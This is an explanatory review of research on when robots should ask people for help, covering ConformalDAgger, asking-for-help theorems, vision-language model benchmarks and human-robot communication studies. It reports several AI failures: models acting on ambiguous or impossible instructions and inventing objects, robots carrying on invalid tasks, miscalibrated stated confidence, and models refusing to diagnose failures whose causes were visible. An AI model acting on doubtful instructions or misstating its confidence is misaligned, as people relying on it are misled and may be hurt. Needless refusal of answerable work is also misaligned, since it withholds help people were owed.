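
Zhao and colleagues first tested ConformalDAgger with a simulated robot that carried a cup to a place the expert preferred. The simulated expert stepped in 20% of the time without being asked. During a series of 15 practice episodes, the expert's preferred place suddenly changed.

In the episode with the change, the share of time under expert control rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with an older method, EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger has the robot ask when several copies of its policy disagree and a classifier also predicts that the robot's action will differ from the expert's. All the copies had learned from demonstrations of the old goal, so they could agree and still be wrong. The share of expert actions that fell outside ConformalDAgger's range peaked at 40% and later settled at 20%. For EnsembleDAgger, it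 peaked at 100% and settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger's extra questions also supplied more examples of the new behaviour, and its retrained policy matched the expert more closely.

Both methods rarely asked for help when the expert did not change. They performed about equally well when the researchers changed the robot's starting position instead of the expert's goal. The experiment therefore supports ConformalDAgger mainly for changes in what a person wants, which sensor-based monitors such as ET-GOA can miss.

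A second test used a real robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. An expert gave 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, then switched to a zigzag during 25 practice runs. The robot using ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, while the one using EnsembleDAgger asked for only slightly more. After retraining, the ConformalDAgger robot made a clearer zigzag. The researchers judged this from the paths it drew, and the test covered only one task.

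Both tests relied on the expert to step in without being asked. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that some feedback is necessary. If an agent neither asks questions nor learns from corrections, and its observations stay the same, it will behave identically whether or not the person's preferences have changed.

### The first moments after a change

Intermittent quantile tracking guarantees that the share of misses approaches the chosen allowance over the long run, whatever changes along the way, but it does not limit when those misses occur. A robot with an allowance of 20% could have 200 misses in 1,000 decisions, all straight after a change, and still meet the guarantee.

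The guarantee is weaker for shorter runs. If scores run from 0 to 1, γ is 0.05 and feedback arrives every time, the published bound lets the error rate differ from its target by up to 21/T after T decisions. With a target of 20%, the rate could be as high as 41% over 100 decisions and 22.1% over 1,000. The simulated cup task lasted at most 100 steps, and ConformalDAgger reset its thresholds before each new episode. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real jobs end before a long-run average can settle.

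They state the same kind of bound for occasional feedback, but it can hold only on average, because the threshold would never move in a run that happened to get no feedback.

A larger step size makes the robot react sooner but can cause the threshold to swing back and forth. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, measure how quickly a method adapts by its recovery time, the number of steps until the error rate returns to its target. On data including electricity prices and a share price around the 2008 financial crisis, the coverage of existing methods (the share of cases in which the prediction range contains the true value) dropped sharply after a change and recovered only gradually.

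One method recalculates its past errors with the newest model each time data arrive. In a simulation with a sudden change, where the predicted ranges were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, they did so 90.5% of the time and averaged 2.9 units wide. A standard method with the same model reached 95.5%, but its ranges averaged 4.1 units. The recalculation is fast only for certain simple models, and the method requires the true answer after every prediction, which a robot rarely gets.

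*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) treats an unusual build-up of misses as a sign that conditions have changed. This method can detect a change soon after it happens, but only after some misses have occurred. That may be acceptable for a robot that wipes a whiteboard, but not for one whose first mistake could injure someone.

### Asking before the first mistake

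*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies tasks in which a single mistake can do irreparable harm. An agent, such as the program that controls a robot, can act on its own or ask a mentor what to do in each of a series of situations. The agent never learns how risky its own actions were, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. It aims to avoid catastrophe over the whole series nearly as well as the mentor would.

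The theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. It need not be perfect, because the theorem compares the agent with the mentor.
- Advice carries over to similar situations, a property the researchers call local generalization. Suppose the agent copies the mentor's action from a situation at distance d. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from the mentor's by at most L × d, where L is a constant.
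- The agent knows a class of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the class is simple enough to learn from examples.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, without the third assumption, an agent must either keep asking at a high rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer in one section teaches the agent nothing about the others.

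Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions across 1,000 sections but asks only 100 questions. It has to guess between two actions in at least 900 sections. With L = 1, each wrong guess carries at most a 1 in 2,000 risk of catastrophe, yet the chance of a catastrophe over the whole series is about two in three, while the mentor would be certain to avoid one.

When all three assumptions hold, the following rule works:

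1. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor.
2. It picks a candidate according to these weights and checks what that policy would do now. It also asks the mentor at random from time to time, to keep the weights up to date.
3. It looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose the same action.
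4. If even that situation is too different, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

Learning from the mentor limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each one can be. For longer runs, the agent uses a stricter definition of "familiar".

Let T be the number of decisions and n the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent's chance of catastrophe over the entire run exceeds the mentor's by at most about T^(−1/(2n+1)). The share of decisions on which the agent asks for help is at most about T^(−1/(4n+2)). Both bounds shrink towards zero as runs get longer.

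### How slowly the questions become rarer

In the follow-up *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to settings where each action affects what happens next and the agent cannot return from some situations. They also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, so it cannot meet the guarantee just by being overly cautious. The improved rule asks for help on at most about a T^(−1/(2n+2)) fraction of decisions.

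The table shows how much longer a run must be to halve the limit on the share of decisions that involve a question, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Quantities describing a situation | 2024 rule | 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times longer | 16 times longer |
| 2 | 1,024 times longer | 64 times longer |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion times longer | 4.2 million times longer |

These are worst-case limits, and an agent might do much better in a particular job. But a robot's position, speed and surroundings easily amount to ten quantities. The researchers say the 2025 algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that data collected beforehand could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

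Both rules also need a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, which the 2025 paper compares to a perfect out-of-distribution detector. Real detectors are far from perfect. For example, they often raised false alarms in the novelty-only tests by Römer and colleagues.

The theorems cover changed surroundings. If a robot enters a new building, its situations will be far from the ones it has asked about, so it asks before its first action there. The theorems don't cover a mentor who changes strategy, because they assume the mentor's policy stays fixed. When an expert switches from straight strokes to a zigzag, the whiteboard looks as familiar as before, and the robot would learn of the switch only through one of its occasional random questions. By contrast, ConformalDAgger had a clear advantage in its simulated tests when the expert changed, but not when the starting position did.

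A robot can also satisfy the theorem by copying a mentor's mistake, for example if the nurse misreads the new patient monitor too.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to many possible environments and hands control to a mentor when acting on its own plan looks risky. The paper proves that the agent's own plan will not cause any event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused that event. The ideal version of the agent is impossible to compute, and the paper leaves practical approximations for later work. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) points out that any approximation can change when such an agent gives up control.

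### When nobody is available to ask

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has no mentor but can choose to do nothing. It starts with a policy that works in familiar conditions but may fail badly elsewhere. Their algorithm tries the policy only in situations that are not too unfamiliar, and stops using it where acting proves harmful. Under their assumptions, its average loss compared with the best possible choices shrinks towards zero.

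They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from the familiar ones, because the agent cannot safely find out where its policy works. Its only safe choice is to do nothing every time, even if acting would have been fine. A robot that faces a severe change and cannot reach anyone would therefore stop and not start again.

This approach requires that doing nothing is always safe, so it could suit a delivery robot that can wait on an empty pavement but not a car at motorway speed.

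## Do today's AI models know when a robot should ask?

Many newer robots use a vision-language model to interpret instructions and plan actions. A designer could let that model decide when to ask a person, by giving it the choice directly or by using its stated confidence as a trigger. Pathak and Krishna tested both approaches on the simulated failures on which the ask-or-act threshold is based. They used six open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), much smaller than the leading commercial models.

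### Failures with a known cause

Researchers may be unable to check a diagnosis of a real failure because nobody knows the true cause. Pathak and Krishna therefore caused the failures themselves. Besides the dropped objects described earlier, they staged failed searches by hiding or removing the object, dimming the lights, or using a name the robot did not know.

Their classifiers needed force data to diagnose dropped objects reliably. For failed searches, images were enough to identify 91.0% of the causes, or 81.3% when the camera angles were not in the training data.

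This check on camera angles showed that the classifier's high score on failures to place an object in a container was misleading. It scored 99.8% from familiar angles but 60.5% from new ones. One cause of these failures was a container out of reach, and the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture.

A model with good judgement would use images to work out why a robot's search failed, but would often decline to judge from images alone why a robot dropped an object.

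### Refusals that depended on the order of the options

Each of the six models received eight images from a failed attempt and a list of possible causes, with "cannot be determined" as the last option. Three chose that option nearly every time, and the other three nearly always named a cause.

Pathak and Krishna then moved the refusal option to the top of the list for the three cautious models. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type, the refusal rate fell from 78–100% to 0–6%, although one alternative wording left it at 25% in one combination. With the refusal option first, Qwen2.5-VL chose whichever option came second for 33 of 35 dropped objects.

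Two models made by NVIDIA, Cosmos-Reason2 and Cosmos3-Nano, still gave no diagnosis for at least 97% of dropped objects. That is appropriate when the cause of a failure is hard to see, but Cosmos3-Nano also gave no diagnosis for at least 61% of failed searches under every version of the list, even though the images usually contained the answer.

The models still diagnosed failures poorly when they had to name a cause instead of refusing. On dropped objects, none did better than a program that always picked the most common cause, which would score 40.0%. For failed searches, that baseline was 30.6%. Pathak and Krishna describe all results from images as at or below the baseline, but their figures show two models above it on failed searches, Pixtral at 41.7% and Cosmos3-Nano at 38.9%. These gaps are only three or four cases out of 36 and could be due to chance.

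The main difficulty was interpreting the images. When Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano were given the key fact about the scene in one sentence, they chose the right cause 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. When they had to describe the cause from images without a list to choose from, they were right 8% and 0% of the time. Neither model mentioned the lighting in dim scenes.

The models' stated confidence was no better as a guide. Qwen2.5-VL gave 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered "cannot be determined". The one useful signal was the probability that Pixtral assigned internally to its chosen answer. Using this probability to decide when to ask achieved 56% of the benefit of asking only when the diagnosis was wrong, while using Pixtral's stated confidence achieved none.

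### Force data as text

The models could not read the force sensor directly, so Pathak and Krishna summarized its readings and the gripper's in ten lines of text. The table shows how often each model then identified why an object had fallen.

| Model | Images | Force text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 31% | 54% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 31% | 51% | 46% |
| Pixtral-12B | 34% | 49% | 46% |
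| Cosmos3-Nano | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 31% | 29% | 29% |

Four models beat the 40% baseline with text alone. Qwen2.5-VL beat it only when given images as well. Llama lost all its improvement when given both text and images, though memory limits meant it saw only four images. A designer therefore has to test which inputs a model can use. *MotorMind* (2026) finds that vision-language models judge a robot's progress imperfectly, and recommends combining their judgements with measurements from the robot.

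### Asking without regard to the cost

A robot that correctly diagnoses 32% of dropped objects should ask a person if the penalty for asking is less than about 5.3 times the penalty for retrying. Pathak and Krishna told the models the penalty for each choice and varied the penalty for asking from 1 to 10.

Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time, regardless of the penalty for asking. InternVL3's rate fell from 97% to 77%, while Llama asked only 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. Cosmos-Reason2 responded to the wording of its instructions rather than the penalty. It asked 89% of the time when the instructions listed the penalties, but 11% when they told it to ask if its chance of being right was below the threshold. It always stated its confidence as 100, so the rule never required it to ask.

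Asking did help, with one reply raising accuracy to between 70% and 81% for the four models with enough data, close to the simulated person's 80% reliability. But that person's replies used nearly the same words as the list of causes. When the replies gave the same information in more natural language, Cosmos3-Nano's accuracy fell from 77% to 48% and Qwen2.5-VL's from 79% to 54%. Cosmos-Reason2 and Llama lost only 3 and 6 percentage points. When told that only half of the object was visible, one model concluded that the robot did not know the object's name.

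The wording of a person's reply can change whether a question is worthwhile. Without help, Cosmos3-Nano was right about 35% of the time, averaged over both types of failure. A reply in familiar words raised this by 42 percentage points and avoided about 4.2 retries, enough to justify a question that is as much trouble as 3 retries. A reply in unfamiliar words raised it by only 13 points and avoided about 1.3 retries, too few to justify the same question. The value of asking therefore depends on both what the person knows and whether the robot understands the answer.

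Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason2 asked narrow questions. They usually asked the person to confirm a suspected cause, even after answering that the cause could not be determined. They never asked "What went wrong?" The simulated person's reply did not depend on the question, so the experiment could not measure the harm from asking a poor question.

### Instructions that a robot should question

Larger commercial models also tend to act when they should ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 1,250 photographs from robot datasets and 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions named an object missing from the photograph, some could refer to several objects, and others were impossible or contradictory, such as "Give me the red wooden block without touching it". A model passed if it declined, asked for clarification or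 proposed to check first.

| Model | All instructions | Absent object | Several possible objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 59.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 47.7% | 3.8% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 Preview | 16.5% | 31.7% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 23.2% | 1.4% |

Google built its commercial model Gemini Robotics-ER to plan robot actions, but it did worse than the company's general-purpose model. GPT-5.4's most common error was picking one plausible object without asking, which it did in 964 cases. In another 430 cases, it invented an object, such as a red card that it proposed to pick up and hand over.

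The first kind of error is sometimes harmless. If someone asks for a red bowl and there are two identical ones, either will probably do, and a question would waste their time. The benchmark still counts acting as a failure, so its scores partly reflect a stricter standard than the ask-or-act calculation. The instructions were also based on scene descriptions generated by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and any mistakes in those descriptions could have produced wrong labels.

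Neither a larger model nor more reasoning solved the problem. GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano passed on 14.2% and 12.5% of instructions, about the same as the full model. Mini's rate fell to 9.8% at its highest reasoning setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model build a workaround instead of recognizing that it should stop.

Changing the models' instructions had a much larger effect. On 1,000 of the tasks, telling models they could decline and listing reasons to do so raised Gemini Robotics-ER's rate from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3%. However, the benchmark contains no ordinary requests, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. These results therefore cannot show whether the models became better at judging when to act or just more reluctant to act.

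People sometimes give robots incomplete requests. In a study by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, 50 people watched videos of homes and wrote 500 questions for a household robot, and 32.4% of the questions lacked necessary information. In a larger test with unanswerable questions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, declined to answer 42.8% of them, compared with 91.2% for people. One such question was whether a bathroom floor was wet when the robot had not visited the bathroom, and someone could fall if the robot guessed that it was dry.

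### Robots that continue with an invalid task

A vision-language-action model, which outputs movements directly, may have no way to ask. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, tested eight such models in simulation, including NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5. They took tasks the robots had learned and changed the instructions to contradict themselves, name missing objects, give false locations or demand something impossible.

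The robots often did the original task even when given invalid instructions. π0.5 completed it in 94.5% of runs with valid instructions and 77.2% of runs with invalid ones. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 92.1% and 63.2%.

A robot could fail an invalid task while still trying to do it. Hou and colleagues examined cases in which a robot completed the valid task but not the invalid version. The arm still moved, on average, 59% to 74% as far towards the original object as it had in the valid run, depending on the model. An operator who sees the task fail therefore cannot conclude that the robot detected the bad instruction.

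Telling these models to check the instruction did not reliably help. With this prompt, π0-FAST completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often when the instruction was invalid, but also 38.8 points less often when it was valid. The extra text seems to have disrupted the model's work in general. A robot using such a model would need a separate component to check instructions and ask questions.

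### Selective questions over several days

*PACT* tests whether a household robot can learn when to ask as it gets to know someone. The experiments used ten people, each with their own personality and routines, and five homes, all in simulation. Each day had 12 hourly steps. At each step, the robot saw part of what the person was doing and tried to help with the rest. It could ask about the person's overall intention, the specific help they needed, or both, up to a daily limit.

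In some trials the robot stayed with one person for five days, either in the same home or in a different one each day. In others it rotated among three people, so what it had recorded about one person could be wrong for the next.

The researchers rated each method by its clarification utility:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that gives the right help 60% of the time without asking has a utility of 0.60. If it asks one question at every step and is then always right, its utility falls to 0.50. If it asks only in the 40% of steps where it would otherwise fail, and is always right, its utility rises to 0.71.

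This measure favours selective asking by design. It ranks the silent robot, which is wrong 40% of the time, above the one that always asks and never fails. It also penalises every question equally and doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be.

Accuracy and question rates are better evidence when taken separately. Robots that could ask questions were generally more accurate than those that couldn't, and they performed more steadily when the person or home changed. A version that learned from a few examples in its instructions asked most often and was highly accurate. A version trained with reinforcement learning was also highly accurate but asked fewer questions, often asking many early on and fewer as it built up a record. Versions that rarely asked sometimes missed information they needed.

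The simulated people always answered truthfully. The trained versions also received feedback at the end of each day on whether their help had been right, even for steps where they had not asked. People in a real household would have to give that feedback, which is a burden too. The robot used open Qwen models, so the benefit could be larger or smaller with a stronger model.

### Which findings may not apply to stronger models

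Pathak and Krishna's findings on option order, confidence and the burden of asking come only from small open models, and stronger models may do better. Yeke and colleagues show that commercial models available in the first half of 2026 also tended to act on doubtful instructions, but their study did not test confidence or the burden of asking.

Newer models ask more often in at least one setting outside robotics. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate computers for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. But across all models, only 24% of questions concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already stated. So asking more often doesn't by itself show that a model recognizes what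 it doesn't know.

Robots may also face commands with several reasonable interpretations. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate their ability to interpret such commands. A system that asked targeted questions produced results that were more consistent and better matched what users wanted.

### A trigger based on measured accuracy

Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on stated costs and accuracy measured before deployment, rather than on the model's confidence. In their tests, using one measured figure for each type of failure worked better than relying on the models' judgement in individual cases.

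That figure can become wrong after a change, as the camera tests illustrate. If a question costs 1, the threshold is about 82%. A robot with the image classifiers described above would store accuracies of 91.0% for failed searches and 99.8% for failed placements, so it would act on its own diagnosis. If someone moved the camera and accuracy fell to 81.3% and 60.5%, the robot should ask in both cases, but it would still act if it relied on the stored figures.

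The robot could update its estimate of its accuracy by recording which repairs work, but this may take too long. Suppose it was right in 20 of 25 staged failures, and a change then reduces its true accuracy from 80% to 40%. If it adds new results to the old ones, the combined figure will fall below the original threshold of 59% only after about 29 more failures, including about 17 wrong repairs.

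A change monitor could shorten this delay. After an alarm, the robot could set aside its old record and ask about each failure, comparing each reply with its own diagnosis until it has built a new record. Under the original assumptions, asking saves 1.6 retries per failure if accuracy has fallen to 40%, but wastes 1.8 if it is still 80%. The approach is therefore worthwhile only if more than about 53% of alarms follow a real drop of this size.

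## Do people do better when the robot tells them more?

A well-timed message is worth sending only if it helps the person do better. Researchers have tested whether messages help by varying how often a robot speaks and what it says. Some information usually helped, but the robot that spoke most did not always help the most.

### Four rates of advice in a cooking game

In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024) had 16 people cook soup with a simulated robot in a video game. Each person played for a minute with each of four versions of the robot in an easy, a medium and a hard kitchen, for 192 trials in total. The harder kitchens had more places where one cook could block the other, and some orders in the hard kitchen needed two kinds of ingredient. A large language model assigned the tasks and wrote the robot's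 messages.

The silent version never spoke, and the passive version responded only to requests. The active version also suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds. The "superactive" version treated the person as a novice and gave instructions for every step.

In the easy kitchen, teams averaged 83.6 points with the passive robot and about 44 across the other three robots. In the medium kitchen, teams scored higher with the superactive robot than with the passive one. In the hard kitchen, teams scored higher with either robot that volunteered advice than with the two that did not, but they did better with the active robot than with the superactive one.

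Liu and colleagues think the superactive robot fell behind because the hard kitchen was too difficult for the language model, so people spent effort judging poor advice. Their evidence is what players wrote afterwards, such as "the robot/agent is not as smart as me". The researchers did not test how well the model could plan in each kitchen by itself. Harder kitchens may also have left players with less attention for any advice, good or bad.

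The scores are uncertain. Liu and colleagues give no effect sizes or significance tests. They also write that the passive robot's score fell from nearly 40 in the easy kitchen to about 10 in the hard one, which conflicts with the average of 83.6. The game stopped while a player and the robot discussed strategy, so the scores leave out discussion time that would delay the meal in a real kitchen.

People sometimes preferred a robot that helped them score less. More than half chose the silent robot for the easy kitchen, although teams scored lowest with it there. In another comparison, apparently in the medium kitchen, 56% preferred the passive robot and nobody preferred the superactive one, although teams had scored nearly twice as much with it. Preferences shifted towards the more active robots as the kitchens became harder.

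From these results, Liu and colleagues derive a rule for how often a robot should give advice.

| | The model can handle the task | The model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **The person can handle the task** | Occasional suggestions | Answers on request, or occasional suggestions |
| **The person cannot** | Instructions for every step | Answers on request, or occasional suggestions |

The experiment did not test this rule, because each version of the robot kept to one rate throughout. The rule also applies only to advice. When a change leaves both the person and the robot unable to cope, the robot should give fewer instructions, but it still has good reason to report that it is unsure.

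### Short cues from a hospital cart

The form of a message can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) studied a robotic crash cart, which holds the drugs and equipment for resuscitating a patient. In groups of three or four, 84 people practised on a manikin for five minutes under each of three conditions. In one, the cart named the drawer to open ("Drawer 1") and flashed all its lights when medication was due. In another, it flashed the lights on the correct drawer and spoke the medication reminders. In the third, it gave no cues.

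People rated their workload lowest with spoken directions and flashing reminders, and highest without cues. After setting aside each person's general tendency to rate high or low, differences between conditions explained 8% to 16% of the variation in workload ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.08 to 0.16) and 38% to 45% of the variation in ratings of the cart's usefulness.

Tanjim and colleagues suggest that people can hear speech wherever they stand, while a team can miss a light if nobody is near the cart. The length of the spoken message also mattered. In a pilot study, people searched through drawers while they waited for the cart to finish saying "Kindly open drawer 1".

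The study supports well-chosen cues more than it supports robots communicating more. A researcher behind the cart listened to the team and chose when to send each cue, so an automatic system might interrupt at worse moments. The results come from questionnaires, not from measurements of speed or medical errors. The analysis treated the 84 people as independent even though teammates shared a session, which can make the results look more certain than they are.

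### Volunteering information before anyone asks

Psychologists who study human teams call it explicit coordination when people give information on request, and implicit coordination when they volunteer it because a teammate will soon need it. A request takes time and attention from both people, and the person asking first has to realize that information is missing.

In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty examined the difference between volunteering information and requesting it. As summarized in *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016), teams that relied more on volunteered information as time pressure rose worked faster than teams that relied on requests, and teams that volunteered more made fewer errors under a heavy workload.

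*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the navy training experiment behind this research. Teams of five ran a simulated warship's combat information centre in low-stress and high-stress scenarios, before and after training. In training, they learned to watch for overloaded teammates, help them, and volunteer information. In some teams, the officer in charge also periodically shared an assessment of the situation, so the others needed to report only what differed from it.

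Green concludes that the training improved performance, but found no conclusive effect of stress level. The scenarios may not have differed enough in stress, and only six teams took part at the site he observed.

A robot can follow the officer's example by stating its plan and then reporting departures from it. The robot in the cardboard-box runs did something similar when it gave a forecast and updated it after a surprise. This only works if the person knows the plan, because otherwise they cannot tell what the robot's silence means.

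Butchibabu and colleagues then looked at which volunteered messages distinguish good teams. Thirteen teams of four delivered coloured blocks in a computer game. Players could not see where their teammates were, so they communicated through preset messages. The easy task was to deliver six blue blocks, and the hard one was to deliver six blocks of mixed colours in a fixed order.

All teams averaged 1.4 messages per block in the easy task and 3.4 in the hard one. Part of the increase came from slower work, since blocks took an average of 15.3 seconds each in the easy task and 26.3 in the hard one. Dividing these averages gives about 5.5 messages a minute in the easy task and 7.8 in the hard one, a rise of roughly 40%.

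The researchers compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest. In the medium and hard tasks, the fastest teams volunteered information at a higher rate and sent more messages per request. In the hard task, they also said more about the next blocks in the sequence, for example "Room A2 contains a yellow block". In the easy task, the slowest teams sent more updates that were not about the next block, such as "I am in Room A1".

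The evidence for talking about the next goal is weaker than the paper suggests. Its p-value is 0.039, but Butchibabu and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.017 to allow for multiple comparisons. The message rates also seem to be per second, so a team that sends the same number of messages in less time would have a higher rate. Fast teams also sent more messages per request, a measure that avoids this problem. But the study cannot show whether volunteering information made teams faster or whether capable teams were both faster and more likely to volunteer information.

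*Analysis of Team Communications* (Hutchins, Hocevar and Kemple, 1999) reviews research on airline crews in which the captains of better crews stated more plans, gave more explanations and issued more warnings. In early results from the paper's own military simulation, low-scoring teams rarely used standard phrases. These findings suggest that a robot should use fixed wording for routine reports and explain more fully when something unusual happens.

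### What the robot is doing, and why

Explanations take longer to read than plain reports, so a robot should give them only if there is evidence that they help. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) tested this with 72 people, 18 for each of four versions of a simulated rescue robot.

The silent version spoke only when it needed help. The transparent version reported what it was doing, such as moving to a named area. The explaining version added a reason, such as which victim it was going to pick up. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once and dropped two kinds of routine report when less than five minutes remained.

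Each person did two tasks. In one, the person and the robot each had their own victims to rescue and hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared the victims, and the robot needed help to carry injured adults and to tell boys from girls. The researchers paused each task twice to ask the person what the robot had found, where it was and what it was doing. The table shows the share of correct answers and the workload scores from the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

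| Robot | Correct answers, separate work | Correct answers, joint work | Workload, separate work | Workload, joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% | 39.4 | 44.6 |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% | 33.9 | 36.7 |
| Explaining | 47% | 71% | 30.2 | 37.2 |

People who worked separately from the silent robot did no better than guessing on the questions, most of which had five possible answers. All three talking robots kept people significantly better informed than the silent one did in that task. When people and the robot worked together, only the explaining robot did significantly better than the silent one, although the adaptive robot did nearly as well as the explaining robot with fewer words.

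People seem to have paid more attention to the robot when they depended on it, but the two tasks are not fully comparable. In joint work, two of the eight questions asked what the robot could not carry or identify, and even the silent robot revealed this when it asked for help.

People trusted all three talking robots more than the silent one and felt they understood the talking robots better. Adding reasons did not significantly increase either rating. The talking robots did not appear to raise workload, which was lower on average than with the silent robot.

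Verhagen and colleagues nevertheless report no significant effect of communication style on team performance. The benefit may have been too small to detect. In joint work, each extra percentage point of correct answers was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance. If better awareness caused that improvement, the 15-point gap between the explaining and silent robots would raise team performance by about 4 points. With 18 people per group, differences between people could easily hide a gain of that size.

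The robot's messages may also have encouraged people to talk. When the work became joint, people sent more messages to the talking robots, but not to the silent one. People who sent more messages tended to be in better-performing teams. Messages from people matter after a change because the robot may depend on the person to report something its sensors cannot detect.

### Commands and unexplained claims

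A robot can also tell people what to do. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) describes an online experiment in which 151 people helped a robot carry a table through a door. The task worked better if the robot faced the door, because its sensors could then detect the exit. The experiment's instructions nudged people towards turning the table the other way.

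In all three conditions, the robot could resist by trying to turn the table in the better direction. When it never spoke, 60% of participants switched to its plan. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% switched. When it could give a command such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone switched.

People in the command condition did significantly better than people in the other two conditions, but the difference between those two (79% and 60%) was not significant. Some people switched after the robot first resisted but before it spoke, so the 100% figure includes people who were not obeying a spoken command.

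Many participants doubted the robot's claim to know best. One wrote that "maybe he was programmed to oppose me". In a follow-up, the robot dropped "I think" and said "I know the best way of doing the task". 90% of participants then switched, not significantly more than the earlier 79%. People still questioned the claim.

Nikolaidis and colleagues treat the claim as an explanation of the robot's action, but it left out the actual reason, which was that the robot needed to face the door to see the exit. The experiment therefore shows that people may distrust a robot that claims competence without giving a reason, not that they reject explanations. The researchers contrast their result with a driving study by Koo and colleagues, in which driving improved with messages that drivers could check by looking, such as "There is an obstacle ahead."

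An equivalence test found that trust ratings were similar in the command and silent conditions. The test did not show that ratings in the "I think I know" condition were similar to those in the silent one, and Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that the claim failed to retain trust. But this result means only that the ratings may have differed, and it doesn't show that trust fell.

The robot in this experiment was always right about the table. If a change had made its plan wrong, a command that everyone follows would be dangerous, whereas a reason would give the person a chance to notice the mistake. For example, if the robot says it is turning to see the exit, someone who knows the exit is now blocked can object.

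### Confidence reports before a task

A confidence report guides how much a person relies on the robot but leaves the decision to them. In a 2022 experiment, Conlon and colleagues had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself. People could switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort.

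Before some tasks, the robot simulated the route 100 times and reported its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". Other participants got a randomly chosen report. In another set of tasks, everyone worked without reports.

Teams failed significantly less often with genuine reports than with none. The effect size was 0.22 on Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship), and the researchers call this moderate. People also aborted more tasks when they saw a report. The scoring encouraged this to some extent, because teams lost 5 points for a failure and only 3 for an abort.

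The researchers measured reliance by comparing how many moves the robot and the person made:

control = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person 10, the result is 0.5. A negative result means the person did most of the driving. People drove more after the robot reported bad or very bad confidence and less after it reported good confidence. Yet their stated trust in the robot did not rise significantly. A report can therefore help people make better decisions about when to rely on a robot without making them trust it more overall.

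People also tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a random report of good confidence could lead someone to let the robot handle a difficult route. The tasks were few and short, so participants had little chance to learn that the random reports were worthless.

The statistics count each task separately, although each person did several, so the result is less certain than the number of tasks suggests.

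### Better confidence from an equally accurate machine

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, tested whether more accurate self-assessment helps when the machine's ability stays the same. Eight people worked with two versions of an image classifier, both of which named the object in a picture correctly 80% of the time. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to take over.

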